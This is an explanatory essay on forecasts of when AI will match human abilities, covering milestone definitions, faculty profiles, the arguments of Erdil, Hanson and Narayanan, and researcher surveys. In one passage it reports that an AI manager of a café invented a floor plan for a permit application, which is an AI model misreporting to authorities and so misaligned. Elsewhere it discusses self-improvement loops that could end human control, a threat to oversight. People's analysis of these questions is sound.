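# When AI will match human abilities, and whether a single system could get there early

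## What is being forecast and what counts as a single system

Human-level artificial intelligence means AI that can do what people do across the whole range of mental abilities. Estimates of when it will arrive run from 2027 to the next century. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, gave a 35–65% chance that an AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) combined the answers of researchers who had published at leading AI venues and arrived at even odds of machines beating people at every task by 2047. The even-odds year for machines able to take over every occupation was 2116, although the two milestones sound nearly the same.

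On the slow view, AI advances gradually and unevenly, and needs decades to match humans across most of their abilities. The early-system claim is that a single system could match or pass humans well before then. People on the two sides are often forecasting different events, so they disagree less often than it seems. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that definitions explain only some of the disagreement, and that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often come to very different conclusions.

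### The milestones

The AI Futures Project tracks a sequence of milestones that begins with programming. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder (AC) as an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company, if it had to choose, would dismiss all its human programmers before it stopped using AI to write code. This definition compares AI alone with humans alone, so a company with an AC might still get more done with both. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative model of when each milestone will arrive, also limits the AC to 5% of the company's computing power.

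Besides writing code, AI research requires choosing a direction, picking the experiments worth running and learning from the results, a skill the group calls research taste. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) has research taste at the level of the best human researcher, and can do everything an AC does as well. The company would prefer the SAR and no human researchers to a team of the best researchers in the world and no AI, which is a stronger human team than in the AC comparison. The definition does not cover law, medicine or management.

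Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the leading human experts in virtually all kinds of mental work. To define "virtually all", the AI Futures Project imagines dropping the system into the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. The system qualifies if it could then fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. It doesn't have to do all of them at once, but it must be able to cover any 10% of them using half of the country's AI-relevant computing power. The first TED-AI could therefore exist while there was still too little hardware to replace most office workers.

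Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Here, "much better" means that the gap between the AI and the best human is at least twice the gap between the best human and the median professional. Both gaps are measured in standard deviations, the usual statistical unit for how far someone stands from the middle of a group. If the best human is 4 standard deviations above the median professional, the threshold is 4 + 2 × 4 = 12 standard deviations above the median, a level no one in a real human population would ever reach.

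The two survey milestones cannot be ranked in a single order with the other four. Human-level machine intelligence (HLMI, which the survey calls "high-level") arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour arrives when the same is true of every occupation. Both exclude only those aspects of work where being human is itself an advantage, as it is for a juror. "Human workers" is a vaguer standard than "top experts", and perhaps a lower one. But HLMI includes physical work such as wiring a house, makes no exception for 5% of tasks, and requires the machine to be cheaper. A superintelligence that worked only through computers would not qualify as HLMI until someone had built robots for the physical work. These two milestones are the most demanding of the six in breadth, so late forecasts for them are not odd in themselves.

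The 69-year gap between the two is odd. An occupation is either a complex task or a bundle of tasks, so HLMI should bring full automation or come close to it. Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ so much, but they suggest some possible reasons. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Before the automation question, respondents had considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking through specific occupations may have made full automation seem harder. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".

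Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the most familiar term, can refer to almost any of these milestones. Sarma and colleagues use it for systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts that a panel of experts and practised forecasters made in April and May 2026 using a narrower definition. According to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean essay on whether such predictions can be scored, the AI had to beat the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median was 2050, slightly later than the older survey's 2047, even though its target leaves out physical work and allows a much higher cost. Different definitions therefore cannot fully explain why the forecasts differ. Lee also points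 to the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, which contains the prediction "AGI 2027" but doesn't define AGI, so nobody will be able to say whether it came true. The AI Futures Project has mostly abandoned the term and uses it only to refer loosely to all of these milestones together.

### Conditions behind a date

Even for a fixed milestone, a forecast date depends on whether the forecaster means when it becomes possible or when it is widely used. Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", but this instruction is easy to overlook. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society, yet they describe full automation of labour as requiring deployment, which the survey's wording rules out. Some respondents may have made the same mistake. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI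 expectations gap*, raise the same issue for economic forecasts, where people may disagree about what AI will be able to do or about how quickly that ability will have real effects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists half a dozen events that people date when they talk about AI timelines, from the existence of a system with particular abilities, through effects in the physical world, to the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

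A forecast date can also refer to either the first system to reach a given ability or the typical one. In the survey's questions about individual tasks, "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build the system in less than a year if it chose to. The answers are therefore about when a system could first be built, which may be before anyone builds it. The AI Futures Project's definitions likewise refer to the leading company. When several laboratories work towards the same goal, the first success usually comes earlier than the average one. Someone who judges AI by the software in an ordinary office will therefore name a later year than someone who follows the best laboratory, and both can be right.

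Forecasts also depend on whether anyone deliberately slows AI development. Lifland and colleagues forecast that an SAR will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, though in the same post they urge the industry to pause or pace its work. Mowshowitz notes that collective action by laboratories or governments would make the dates later. Someone who expects such action could accept every technical judgement behind the 2027 date and still forecast a later year.

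### How to read a median

A median forecast is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Half of the probability lies after that year, and some of it may lie much later.

According to the AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland's December 2025 forecast gave the AC a 10% chance of arriving by the middle of 2027, 50% by the middle of 2032 and 90% by 2085. The first two dates are five years apart, and the last two are more than fifty years apart. Lifland has since moved to much earlier dates, but forecasts are often lopsided in this way, because progress can stall for decades and a future milestone cannot arrive before today. Someone quoting only "2032" would leave out both the 10% chance of an AC within about eighteen months and the 10% chance of none for sixty years.

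A survey median involves more processing. Each respondent in the survey by Grace and colleagues gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each set of three (a gamma distribution, which allows a long tail of late dates), averaged the curves, and found the year when the average reached 50%, which was 2047. Individual respondents' answers lay far to both sides of that year. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement.

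### Ten faculties and one system

The milestones give little detail about which abilities a system might have or lack. The most developed scheme for describing these comes from a Google DeepMind group. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides human cognition into ten faculties, based on what a system can accomplish, not how it does so.

Eight of the ten are basic:

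- Perception: extracting and processing information from the senses.
- Generation: producing outputs, including speech, text, movement and the control of a computer.
- Attention: focusing on particular parts of a scene, a thought or a task.
- Learning: acquiring new knowledge and skills through experience, study or instruction.
- Memory: storing and retrieving information over time.
- Reasoning: drawing valid conclusions by applying logical principles.
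- Metacognition: knowing about one's own thinking, and monitoring and controlling it.
- Executive functions: planning, holding back an inappropriate response, and switching flexibly between ways of thinking.

The other two are composites that each use several basic faculties at once. Problem solving is finding effective solutions in a particular domain, and social cognition is interpreting social information and responding appropriately.

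To compare a system with people, Burnell and colleagues would first test it on a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the answers cannot have been in the system's training data, and an independent party should check them. A large sample of people would then do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The system's score for each of the ten faculties is the percentage of people it outperforms, and the ten scores together form its profile.

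The result depends heavily on which people the system is compared with. The proposed sample represents adults with at least an upper secondary education, so a system above the median in all ten faculties has matched half of such adults, which is far short of TED-AI. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, but the group would still want further scrutiny, since no practical sample contains the full range of human ability. A system below the median in one or more faculties would probably struggle with some real-world tasks. One that cannot plan should fail at long tasks with many steps, and one with poor social understanding should fail in complicated dealings with people. These links are plausible, but the group concedes that researchers still have to demonstrate them. Good tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition were also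 scarce when the paper appeared, and without them researchers cannot fully profile any real system.

Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, over testing the bare model, because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together and a model without its tools behaves differently from the one people use. However, if the system can search the internet, a test meant to measure its memory for historical events will measure its searching instead.

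On this approach, a single system is one trained model with its tools and any number of running copies. Ten separately built products that each excel in one ability would not count as a single system, because no one could give them a job that needs planning, memory and tact together. A model that passes some of its work to other AI programs is a borderline case, but the DeepMind group would count those programs as part of the system if they are built in.

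### Three dates for the same system

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a system scores 2 standard deviations above the human median in eight faculties, which is better than about 98% of people. In perception and social cognition it scores 3 below the median, which is worse than nearly everyone. Its scores rise by 1 standard deviation a year in the strong faculties and by 0.25 in the weak ones. Suppose also that AI research uses only the strong faculties, and that matching the best human researchers requires scoring 4 above the median in each.

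| Yardstick | Score today | Score needed | When the system gets there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the ten faculties | +1 | 0 | About 14 months ago |
| Skill at AI research | +2 | +4 | In 2 years |
| Weakest faculty | −3 | 0 | In 12 years |

The average is (8 × 2 − 2 × 3) / 10 = 1, already above the human median. This is a poor guide to generality, because a surplus in reasoning does not make up for a deficit in social cognition when a job needs both. Burnell and colleagues hold, more strictly, that a system behind humans in even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. By that standard the weakest faculty sets the date, which is twelve years away, and the slow view seems natural. Someone who focuses on research skill could accept every number in the table and still think the important event is two years away.

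Public opinion shows a similar split between how advanced AI's best abilities will be and how many tasks it will be able to do. Sacher and colleagues found that 39% of American adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, while only 5% of American workers expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then.

### Three readings of the early-system claim

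The claim that one system could surpass humans early can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The claim that a single system could get there early can be read as a claim about breadth, meaning that one general model gains most faculties together, so that whatever improves its reasoning also improves its memory, planning and grasp of other people. If that is true, the toy example is wrong to have two faculties improve slowly while eight improve quickly. But this reading doesn't imply a date, because the faculties could improve together and still take thirty years to reach human level.

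The claim that a single system could get there early can mean that the leading system will pass humans long before AI in general does, while most products in use remain well behind. The relevant measure is then the gap between the best laboratory and the rest, which could be large even if the leading system were quite narrow.

The claim can also be about research. A system strong in AI research but weak elsewhere builds successors, and the successors close the remaining gaps. Mowshowitz expects an SAR to lead quickly to a TED-AI. In the toy example, suppose the system takes over the research after two years, and perception and social cognition then improve by 1 a year instead of 0.25. They are at −2.5 when it takes over, so they reach the human median four and a half years from the start instead of twelve. But if the obstacle is something better research can't speed up, such as data that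 takes years to collect, they still take twelve years. The main uncertainty in this reading is therefore how far skill at AI research carries over to everything else, and the AI Futures Project calls its own translation from one to the other "very rough". Strictly speaking, the system that finally passes humans would also be a descendant of the one that started the process.

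## Why some expect human-level ability to take decades

Some people who expect human-level AI to take decades think AI systems will go on lacking important human abilities. Others think the abilities may come soon, but that businesses, professions and governments will need decades to put them to use. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who worry little about catastrophic risks from AI expect AGI very soon but think AI will take a very long time to transform the real world.

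Most writers who expect human-level AI to take decades make arguments about both its abilities and its adoption, often in the same essay. Only the arguments about ability can count directly against the claim that a single system could match human abilities early, because slow adoption would not change when such a system first exists.

### Moravec's paradox

In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. Moravec argued that natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to refine how animals' brains handle perception and movement, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. On this account, people find reasoning harder than seeing because they are still bad at reasoning but superb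 at seeing.

If that is right, success at reasoning doesn't give an AI the older faculties, and engineers have to master each one separately. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the research group Epoch AI, developed this argument in more detail in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024). The human genome is far too small to specify the connections in a brain. Erdil estimates that the genome holds about 400 megabytes, while 100 trillion connections at one byte each would take 100 terabytes. Evolution must therefore have worked on the brain's design and on how it learns, and improved these most for skills that are both very old and very important for survival.

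Erdil suggests looking at how much people differ as a rough way to spot such skills. Almost everyone has good muscle control, while one mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another. A large gap between the typical person and the best suggests that natural selection has done little to improve the skill, so AI should master it sooner. Erdil listed software engineering, writing novels, and the abstract parts of mathematics and scientific research, including AI research, as early candidates, and the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons as late ones.

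Moravec's paradox is an argument about ability, but it supports the slow view less than it seems to. A system whose only serious weakness was clumsy hands would not qualify as HLMI, which includes wiring a house. It could still be a Superhuman AI Researcher, and even a TED-AI, since that milestone covers only remote jobs. Taken at face value, the paradox implies that AI will succeed early in the very area where an intelligence explosion would start.

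Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, holds the slow view but is a prominent critic of the paradox. He argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, that nobody has ever tested it. A fair test would need a sample of all tasks, and researchers ignore two large groups of them. Some tasks, such as judging how bright an image is, are easy for both people and computers. Others, such as predicting stock prices, are hard for both. Once these are left out, the only tasks that remain are easy for one and hard for the other. Narayanan also notes that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning produced a sudden jump in object recognition around 2012. Robotics could improve just as suddenly.

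The same essay rejects the other half of the paradox, that reasoning is easy for machines. Computers reason well in closed domains such as chess, where the rules are complete and feedback is instant. Narayanan thinks that in law or medicine they may be limited by the lack of a quick way to check millions of arguments and by gaps in the world's knowledge.

AI's record since 2024 fits Erdil's list fairly well, because coding and mathematics have become AI's strongest subjects. But answers in both can also be checked automatically, and Wiblin reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July 2026, that many observers consider the density of feedback the best predictor of where AI improves fastest. The two explanations lead to different predictions about jobs such as running a company. Erdil expected AI to take over substantial parts of senior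 management relatively early, because people vary so much in how well they do it. The feedback explanation implies slower progress, because feedback on a manager's decisions is slow and ambiguous. So far the feedback explanation looks better for such jobs.

### Hanson's extrapolation

Moravec's paradox gives an order of events but no dates. In *AI Progress Estimate*, a blog post begun in 2012, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a way to estimate them. Hanson, who had worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993, asked people with about twenty years in a subfield how far it had come in that time, as a fraction of the distance from its starting point to human level. His own answer, for work on probability, was 5–10%, with no noticeable acceleration.

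Over the next five years, about fifteen experts answered. Melanie Mitchell estimated 5% for analogical reasoning, Claire Cardie 20% for natural language, and Aaron Dollar less than 1% for robotic grasping. Boi Faltings said constraint satisfaction (finding solutions that obey a set of rules) had already passed human level twenty years earlier.

Suppose an expert in 2012 says their subfield has come 5% of the way to human-level ability in the past 20 years. At that rate, 0.25% a year, the remaining 95% would take 380 years, and the subfield would reach human level in 2392. An answer of 10% leaves 180 years, and an answer of 20% leaves 80. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applies this calculation to all the answers Hanson collected and finds a median date of 2392, the same as in this example.

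The calculation assumes a constant pace, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. If the pace instead doubles every ten years, and was already doing so during the expert's career, the subfield would reach human-level ability in a little under 40 years rather than 380. If the first decade contributed one unit of progress, the second contributed two, and those three units are the 5%. The remaining 95% is 57 units, and the next four decades would contribute 4, 8, 16 and 32 units, or 60 in total. Among the nine of Hanson's experts with a recorded view on the pace, four thought it was rising, three thought it was steady and two thought it was falling.

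AI Impacts also explicitly assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. This treats progress in each subfield as independent. If a system needs nearly all of the subfields, human-level AI will arrive even later, when the slowest ones reach human level. But if one general method advances many subfields at once, past progress in each is a poor guide to future progress.

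In a larger survey in 2016, machine-learning researchers answered a similar question, and their answers implied a median wait of 36 years from 2020, a tenth of the wait implied by Hanson's sample. Hanson noted that his sample contained only people with at least twenty years in their field, and asked AI Impacts to apply the same limit or check how experience affected the answers. With that limit the wait rose to 142 years, though only eight respondents had that much experience. The answers of those with less than ten years' experience implied a wait of 24 years. Experienced researchers may have a better sense of how slowly a field moves. Or most of the progress may have happened recently, in which case averaging over a long career understates the recent pace. Two-thirds of all respondents said that progress was accelerating, which favours the second explanation.

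Language is the clearest evidence against assuming a constant pace. Cardie's estimate of 20%, given in 2013, implies human-level language ability in 2093. Henry Kautz's estimate of 10%, given in 2016, implies 2196, although Kautz also reported that progress had noticeably accelerated. Fluent chatbots have made both dates look much too late. The method failed badly on language, which turned out to be the most important ability, but it may still be informative about some others, since hardly anything comparable has happened in robotic grasping.

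Hanson has other reasons for expecting a long wait. According to notes in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he sees little difference between the current boom and earlier ones. He argues that if nobody knows how much research remains and progress rarely comes in large jumps, there is no good reason to think human-level AI is five years away. In an article for TheBlaze, *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he gave a median of roughly 2150 and was "pretty sure" it would not come within thirty years, because AI's share of the economy was small and rising slowly. That share is still small but no longer rising slowly. Wiblin puts the industry's investment in 2026 at about $600 billion, roughly half a percent of world output.

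### Learning on the job

A more specific argument than extrapolations like Hanson's is that AI lacks people's ability to learn on the job. A new employee is often of limited use for months while picking up tacit knowledge, the things nobody has written down, such as which shortcuts are safe and which client needs careful handling. Developers train a language model before they release it, and the model can then keep notes, but it doesn't keep improving through practice as an employee does.

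In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) argues that people improve their mental representation of a problem as they work on it, so they can sleep on it and come back better at it. Narayanan holds that current AI systems cannot do this. Research on continual learning, which aims to let a model learn after release, has mostly focused on stopping models from forgetting old facts and skills. Narayanan concludes that there is "still a very long way to go" to humanlike AI, but calls these ideas hypotheses that need testing.

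The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport is more categorical. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (September 2026), he writes that superintelligence, if it is possible at all, is many key innovations away and that enlarging language models won't be nearly enough. He calls the idea that the models will find those innovations themselves an old rhetorical device. His claim is purely about ability, but it concerns superintelligence, which is a much higher bar than human level, and he gives no date.

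Recent history should make people cautious about claiming that AI cannot match humans without a particular advance. Wiblin recalls that in 2025, interviews by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel popularised the view that AI could not do significant jobs without continual learning, far greater reliability or some other major change in design. In the last months of that year, AI agents became good enough for programmers to hand them whole projects. As far as Wiblin could tell, there had been no progress on continual learning. More computing power and training had made mistakes rarer, which matters greatly for long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error in 37% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time does so in 90%. Patel has since changed his mind and, Mowshowitz reports, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

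Carl Frey and Michael Osborne made the same mistake in 2013, when they predicted that computers could take over a job only as far as programmers could plan for every contingency. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* notes that later developments overturned this prediction, because models learned from data what no programmer had spelled out. Models can clearly learn some tacit knowledge this way, but knowledge that leaves no trace in any data is a harder case.

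AI still has a lot of trouble with jobs that are messier than programming. Wiblin compares several tests. On GDPval, OpenAI's set of well-specified office tasks from 44 professions, AI graders preferred the human's answer to the best model's less than 5% of the time. But in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine, models were making about $10,000, while the benchmark's creators think a good human player would make over $60,000. On AA-Briefcase, which imitates a month of work in fields such as product management, the leading model met every requirement of a task only about 3% of the time.

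The company Andon Labs went further and put AI managers in charge of real businesses. The AI manager of its café in Stockholm hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it also missed order deadlines, invented a floor plan for a permit application and bought 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. The balance of a shop in San Francisco fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of the rent. Most new cafés fail under human managers too, so the losses prove little about the AI managers' ability. Their odd purchases and near absence of long-term strategy are better evidence that they fall short of human managers.

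These results are for models from the first half of 2026, and Wiblin says the models were getting better at messy work too. Nobody has a common scale for the two kinds of work, so it is unclear whether the gap is closing. Learning on the job is still the slow view's best argument about ability, because most jobs require it and AI does it badly. How much this weakness would delay an early system depends on whether AI research is also messy work, and Erdil thinks it is.

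### Erdil's case for long timelines

The fullest quantitative case for a long wait is Erdil's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (April 2025), which gave a median of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work and a 30% chance of ten years or less. Erdil based the forecast on the trend in revenue because no benchmark measures the ability to automate remote work and "impressiveness" has no units.

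Workers around the world earn perhaps $20 trillion a year in jobs that people can do from home. If AI did all of that work, the industry's revenue should be somewhere near that figure. The revenue of NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, would reach that figure in seven or eight years if it kept growing at the same percentage rate. Erdil expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and then grew about ten times more slowly. He forecast that the growth rate would fall by around 30% with each doubling. At a steady rate of one doubling a year, seven doublings take seven years. If the first takes a year and the growth rate then falls by 30% with each doubling, the seventh alone takes eight and a half years and all seven take 26.

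Revenue measures what customers pay for, so this part of the case is mainly about how much AI is used. A laboratory could have a system able to do any remote job years before its revenue reached $20 trillion. The slowdown also hasn't come yet. Wiblin reports that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at an annualised rate of 700%, or eightfold per year, in the six months before July 2026. This is the reverse of what Erdil expected, though it covers only two companies over a short period.

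Erdil's argument about ability is that AI research depends on computing power for experiments and data from the real world, as well as on thinking. If AI supplied a thousand times more thinking while the chips and data stayed the same, Erdil expects that progress would soon stall. Important improvements in software often work only at large scale, so researchers can't find them with small experiments. To grow all the inputs together, the world would have to build more chip factories, data centres and power stations, and collect more data. Erdil thinks AI can eventually make this happen very fast, but only after it has automated much of the economy.

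Limits on the supply of chips lend some support to this view. According to Wiblin, the number of machines that print advanced chips grows by only about 20% a year. AI companies have expanded faster than that by taking over production that used to serve phones and games. By about 2030 they will be using so much of the total that they can no longer grow this way, and Wiblin expects slower progress after that unless something new has turned up.

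Erdil also denies that skill at reasoning is enough to automate a job. Describing a researcher's work as writing code and thinking about results leaves out a great deal of detail, so he sees no reason for AI to automate research much sooner than other remote work. This qualifies the essay on Moravec's paradox, which listed only the abstract parts of research among the tasks to be automated early. Erdil also expects AI's speed advantage to shrink as tasks become more like ordinary work. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about a thousand times faster at translation, but Erdil put the advantage at less than tenfold for multi-step online research.

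From this he inferred that AI will at first need at least as much computing power as the brains it replaces. If each human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, all of them together perform perhaps 10²⁵. At the end of 2024 NVIDIA's data-centre chips managed about 4 × 10²¹, some 2,000 times less. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate and the world spends $10 trillion a year on them, their total computing power will exceed that of all human brains within 20 years. But that much would be needed to replace the world's remote workers. A single system that equalled a top expert would need only a tiny fraction of it, so the calculation is little help in predicting when the first such system could exist.

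Some evidence goes against Erdil's expectation that AI's cost advantage over humans would shrink on longer tasks. Wiblin cites an analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, of the software tasks that the evaluation group METR uses. As the tasks became longer, the cost of having AI complete them stayed at around 3% of the human cost. These are clean programming tasks, however, and messy work could still be more expensive.

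### The debate of November 2026

Erdil, by then a researcher at Google DeepMind, restated his position in a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). His median estimate for full automation was 2040. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%.

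Erdil traced the difference to the "software-only singularity", a scenario in which a company's AI finds ways to use a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data more efficiently. This produces better AI, which finds further improvements. The loop would have to continue through many orders of magnitude of efficiency to deliver something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil said the evidence was too weak for high confidence that this would happen, and gave it a 10–20% chance over the next three years.

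Kokotajlo answered that full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027, and that a large acceleration would probably follow. He expected weaknesses such as the amount of data models need to learn to disappear fairly quickly after that. This replies directly to the argument from learning on the job by treating the inability to learn from experience as a research problem that automated researchers could solve. The reply works only if AI can automate research while it still has that weakness, which Erdil had doubted in 2025.

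Erdil's forecasts have moved earlier over the years, though they are for different milestones. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* records a median of 2055–2060 for economic growth in the United States to exceed 5% a year. In 2025 his median for the automation of remote work was about 2045. His 2040 date for "full automation" in the 2026 discussion is a further move of five years or more, if the term includes at least all remote work. He also now considers a sudden acceleration more likely. In 2025 he gave about a 10% chance to a tenfold speed-up in AI software over a decade, with little growth in computing power. He now gives a similar event at least the same chance within three years.

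Erdil, the best-known quantitative defender of long timelines, no longer treats the early-system claim as far-fetched, though he thinks it is probably wrong. He and Kokotajlo agreed that the gap between 20% and 50% is not huge and that the world needs a plan in either case. For 2027, Kokotajlo predicted superintelligence. Erdil predicted AI that can beat any game on Steam, the online games store, and robots that do simple physical tasks such as folding laundry at about human speed. Such robots would be a notable advance in the skills that Moravec's paradox implies AI will acquire last.

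### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also of Princeton, have written the most influential argument that AI's economic and social effects will be slow, "on the timescale of decades" (quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*). Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet. They call AI "normal" because they expect people to adopt and control it as they did those technologies, though they accept that it may be as transformative as the industrial revolution.

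They divide the path from a discovery to its effects into stages, and Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example of each. Researchers develop a method or capability, such as large language models. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early adopters find uses for the products, such as making simple apps for themselves. Finally, people and organisations adapt what they do to the technology, which might mean software that differs for every user.

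A capable method isn't necessarily a dependable product. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time may handle the same 70% of tasks every time, in which case a business can give it those tasks and keep the rest. Or it may fail unpredictably on 30% of attempts at any task, which makes it nearly useless without supervision. Narayanan told the July conference that both agents get the same score on common benchmarks. His group measured agents' consistency, robustness to small changes, ability to recognize their own errors, and severity of failures. Over roughly two years of models, accuracy rose dramatically, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

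Adoption then faces obstacles outside the model. Firms have to connect AI to their existing systems, professions have to make their tacit knowledge available to it, and governments have to change rules that prohibit some uses. Adaptation is slower still, because it means reorganising work. Factories took 40 years to replace steam power with electricity. Waymo began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years ago, and many policymakers are only now reacting to them.

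Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) use software engineering as a test case because programmers adopted AI very quickly and face few regulations. Their paper, *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, divides the job into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product for which someone is accountable. They cite a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub in which AI agents multiplied the lines of code by eight but increased the number of releases by only 30%. They conclude that the limit is the human work before and after coding, and that better models alone won't remove it.

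That is good evidence that fast coding doesn't produce equally fast results, but weaker evidence about a future system that could also handle decisions and delivery. The argument depends partly on the claim that society can choose to keep people accountable through law and professional norms, even if the technical barriers disappear.

Almost all of this argument concerns how quickly people adopt AI rather than how quickly its abilities improve. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) more or less says so when it warns that anyone who came round to the normal-technology thesis because GPT-5 was disappointing may have misunderstood it. By the same reasoning, an astonishing model would not refute the thesis. Slow adoption could delay ability only if AI had to learn from deployment, for example by acquiring tacit knowledge inside many firms. In that case, a laboratory could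 not build a fully general system alone, and the slow stages of adoption would come before human-level ability instead of after it. A system that needed only research skill would largely avoid this delay.

*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates three predictions that usually go together: that AI will soon automate most AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that the world will change radically soon afterwards. Narayanan takes a different position on each. In the July keynote, he called recursive self-improvement achievable in a laboratory but denied that it would automatically lead to superintelligence, because some obstacles lie outside any computer. Clinical trials take 10–15 years, and chaos theory rules out precise weather forecasts a year ahead. He also firmly rejected the idea that any laboratory milestone would suddenly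 put everyone out of work.

The clinical-trial example shows why even the second position is partly about how AI is used. A system could be far better than any human at designing drugs and still have to wait for trials. It would count as superintelligence under the AI Futures Project's definition, which compares AI with the best humans and doesn't require it to have cured a disease.

By September 2026 Narayanan had softened his position on AI's abilities. His group had found that AI agents lacked creativity and judgement in open-ended research, but in a note on Anthropic's automation figures, he set those findings aside because AI might overcome these limits "in the near future". He argued instead that individual researchers can become more productive while science as a whole slows down, especially if everyone uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas. He also argued that when AI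 does every task that someone can specify, people will still have the work in between, which is hard to formalise and keeps them in control. He warned that a fully closed loop of self-improvement could end that control, and proposed regulating it. His expectation of gradual change therefore depends partly on whether companies and governments choose to keep people in the process.

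## What surveys of researchers and forecasting panels expect

The slow view extends beyond a few well-known writers. Large groups of AI researchers and experienced forecasters mostly give human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by around the middle of the century. These dates deserve less trust than their precision suggests, because a small change in the wording of the question can move them by decades, and most respondents answered before the events of autumn 2026.

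### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, led the best-known survey of researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The 2022 round covered authors from two conferences and received 738 answers. The 2023 round covered six venues and received 2,778, as Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report in the journal version of the survey paper.

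Between those two rounds, the forecast date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047. Sarma and colleagues note that the corresponding date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. ChatGPT came out between the two rounds and is a likely cause of these shifts. Even in this survey, the combined 2023 answers put the chance of HLMI by 2027 at 10%.

AI Impacts asked the HLMI question in two forms in 2023 and received 1,714 answers. Half of the participants named the number of years until HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half gave the probability that it would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. Sarma and colleagues report that framing can shift the date by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same, although someone with a settled view could describe the same curve in either form. This shift is about as large as the whole change between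 the 2022 and 2023 results, but it doesn't explain that change, since both rounds mixed the two forms. Because framing has such a large effect, the difference between a median of 2047 and one of 2057 carries little information.

### Tasks and occupations

Wording has a much larger effect when the definition changes too. In 2023, respondents forecast a wait of 24 years when asked about every task and 93 years when asked about every occupation, though the two milestones should nearly coincide.

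Grace's team put the two questions to different participants, so no individual contradicted themselves. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a summary of the results, reports that people who got the labour question also gave much later dates in previous rounds. In 2022 the gap was 104 years. Because the gap recurs, an odd sample in one year can't explain it.

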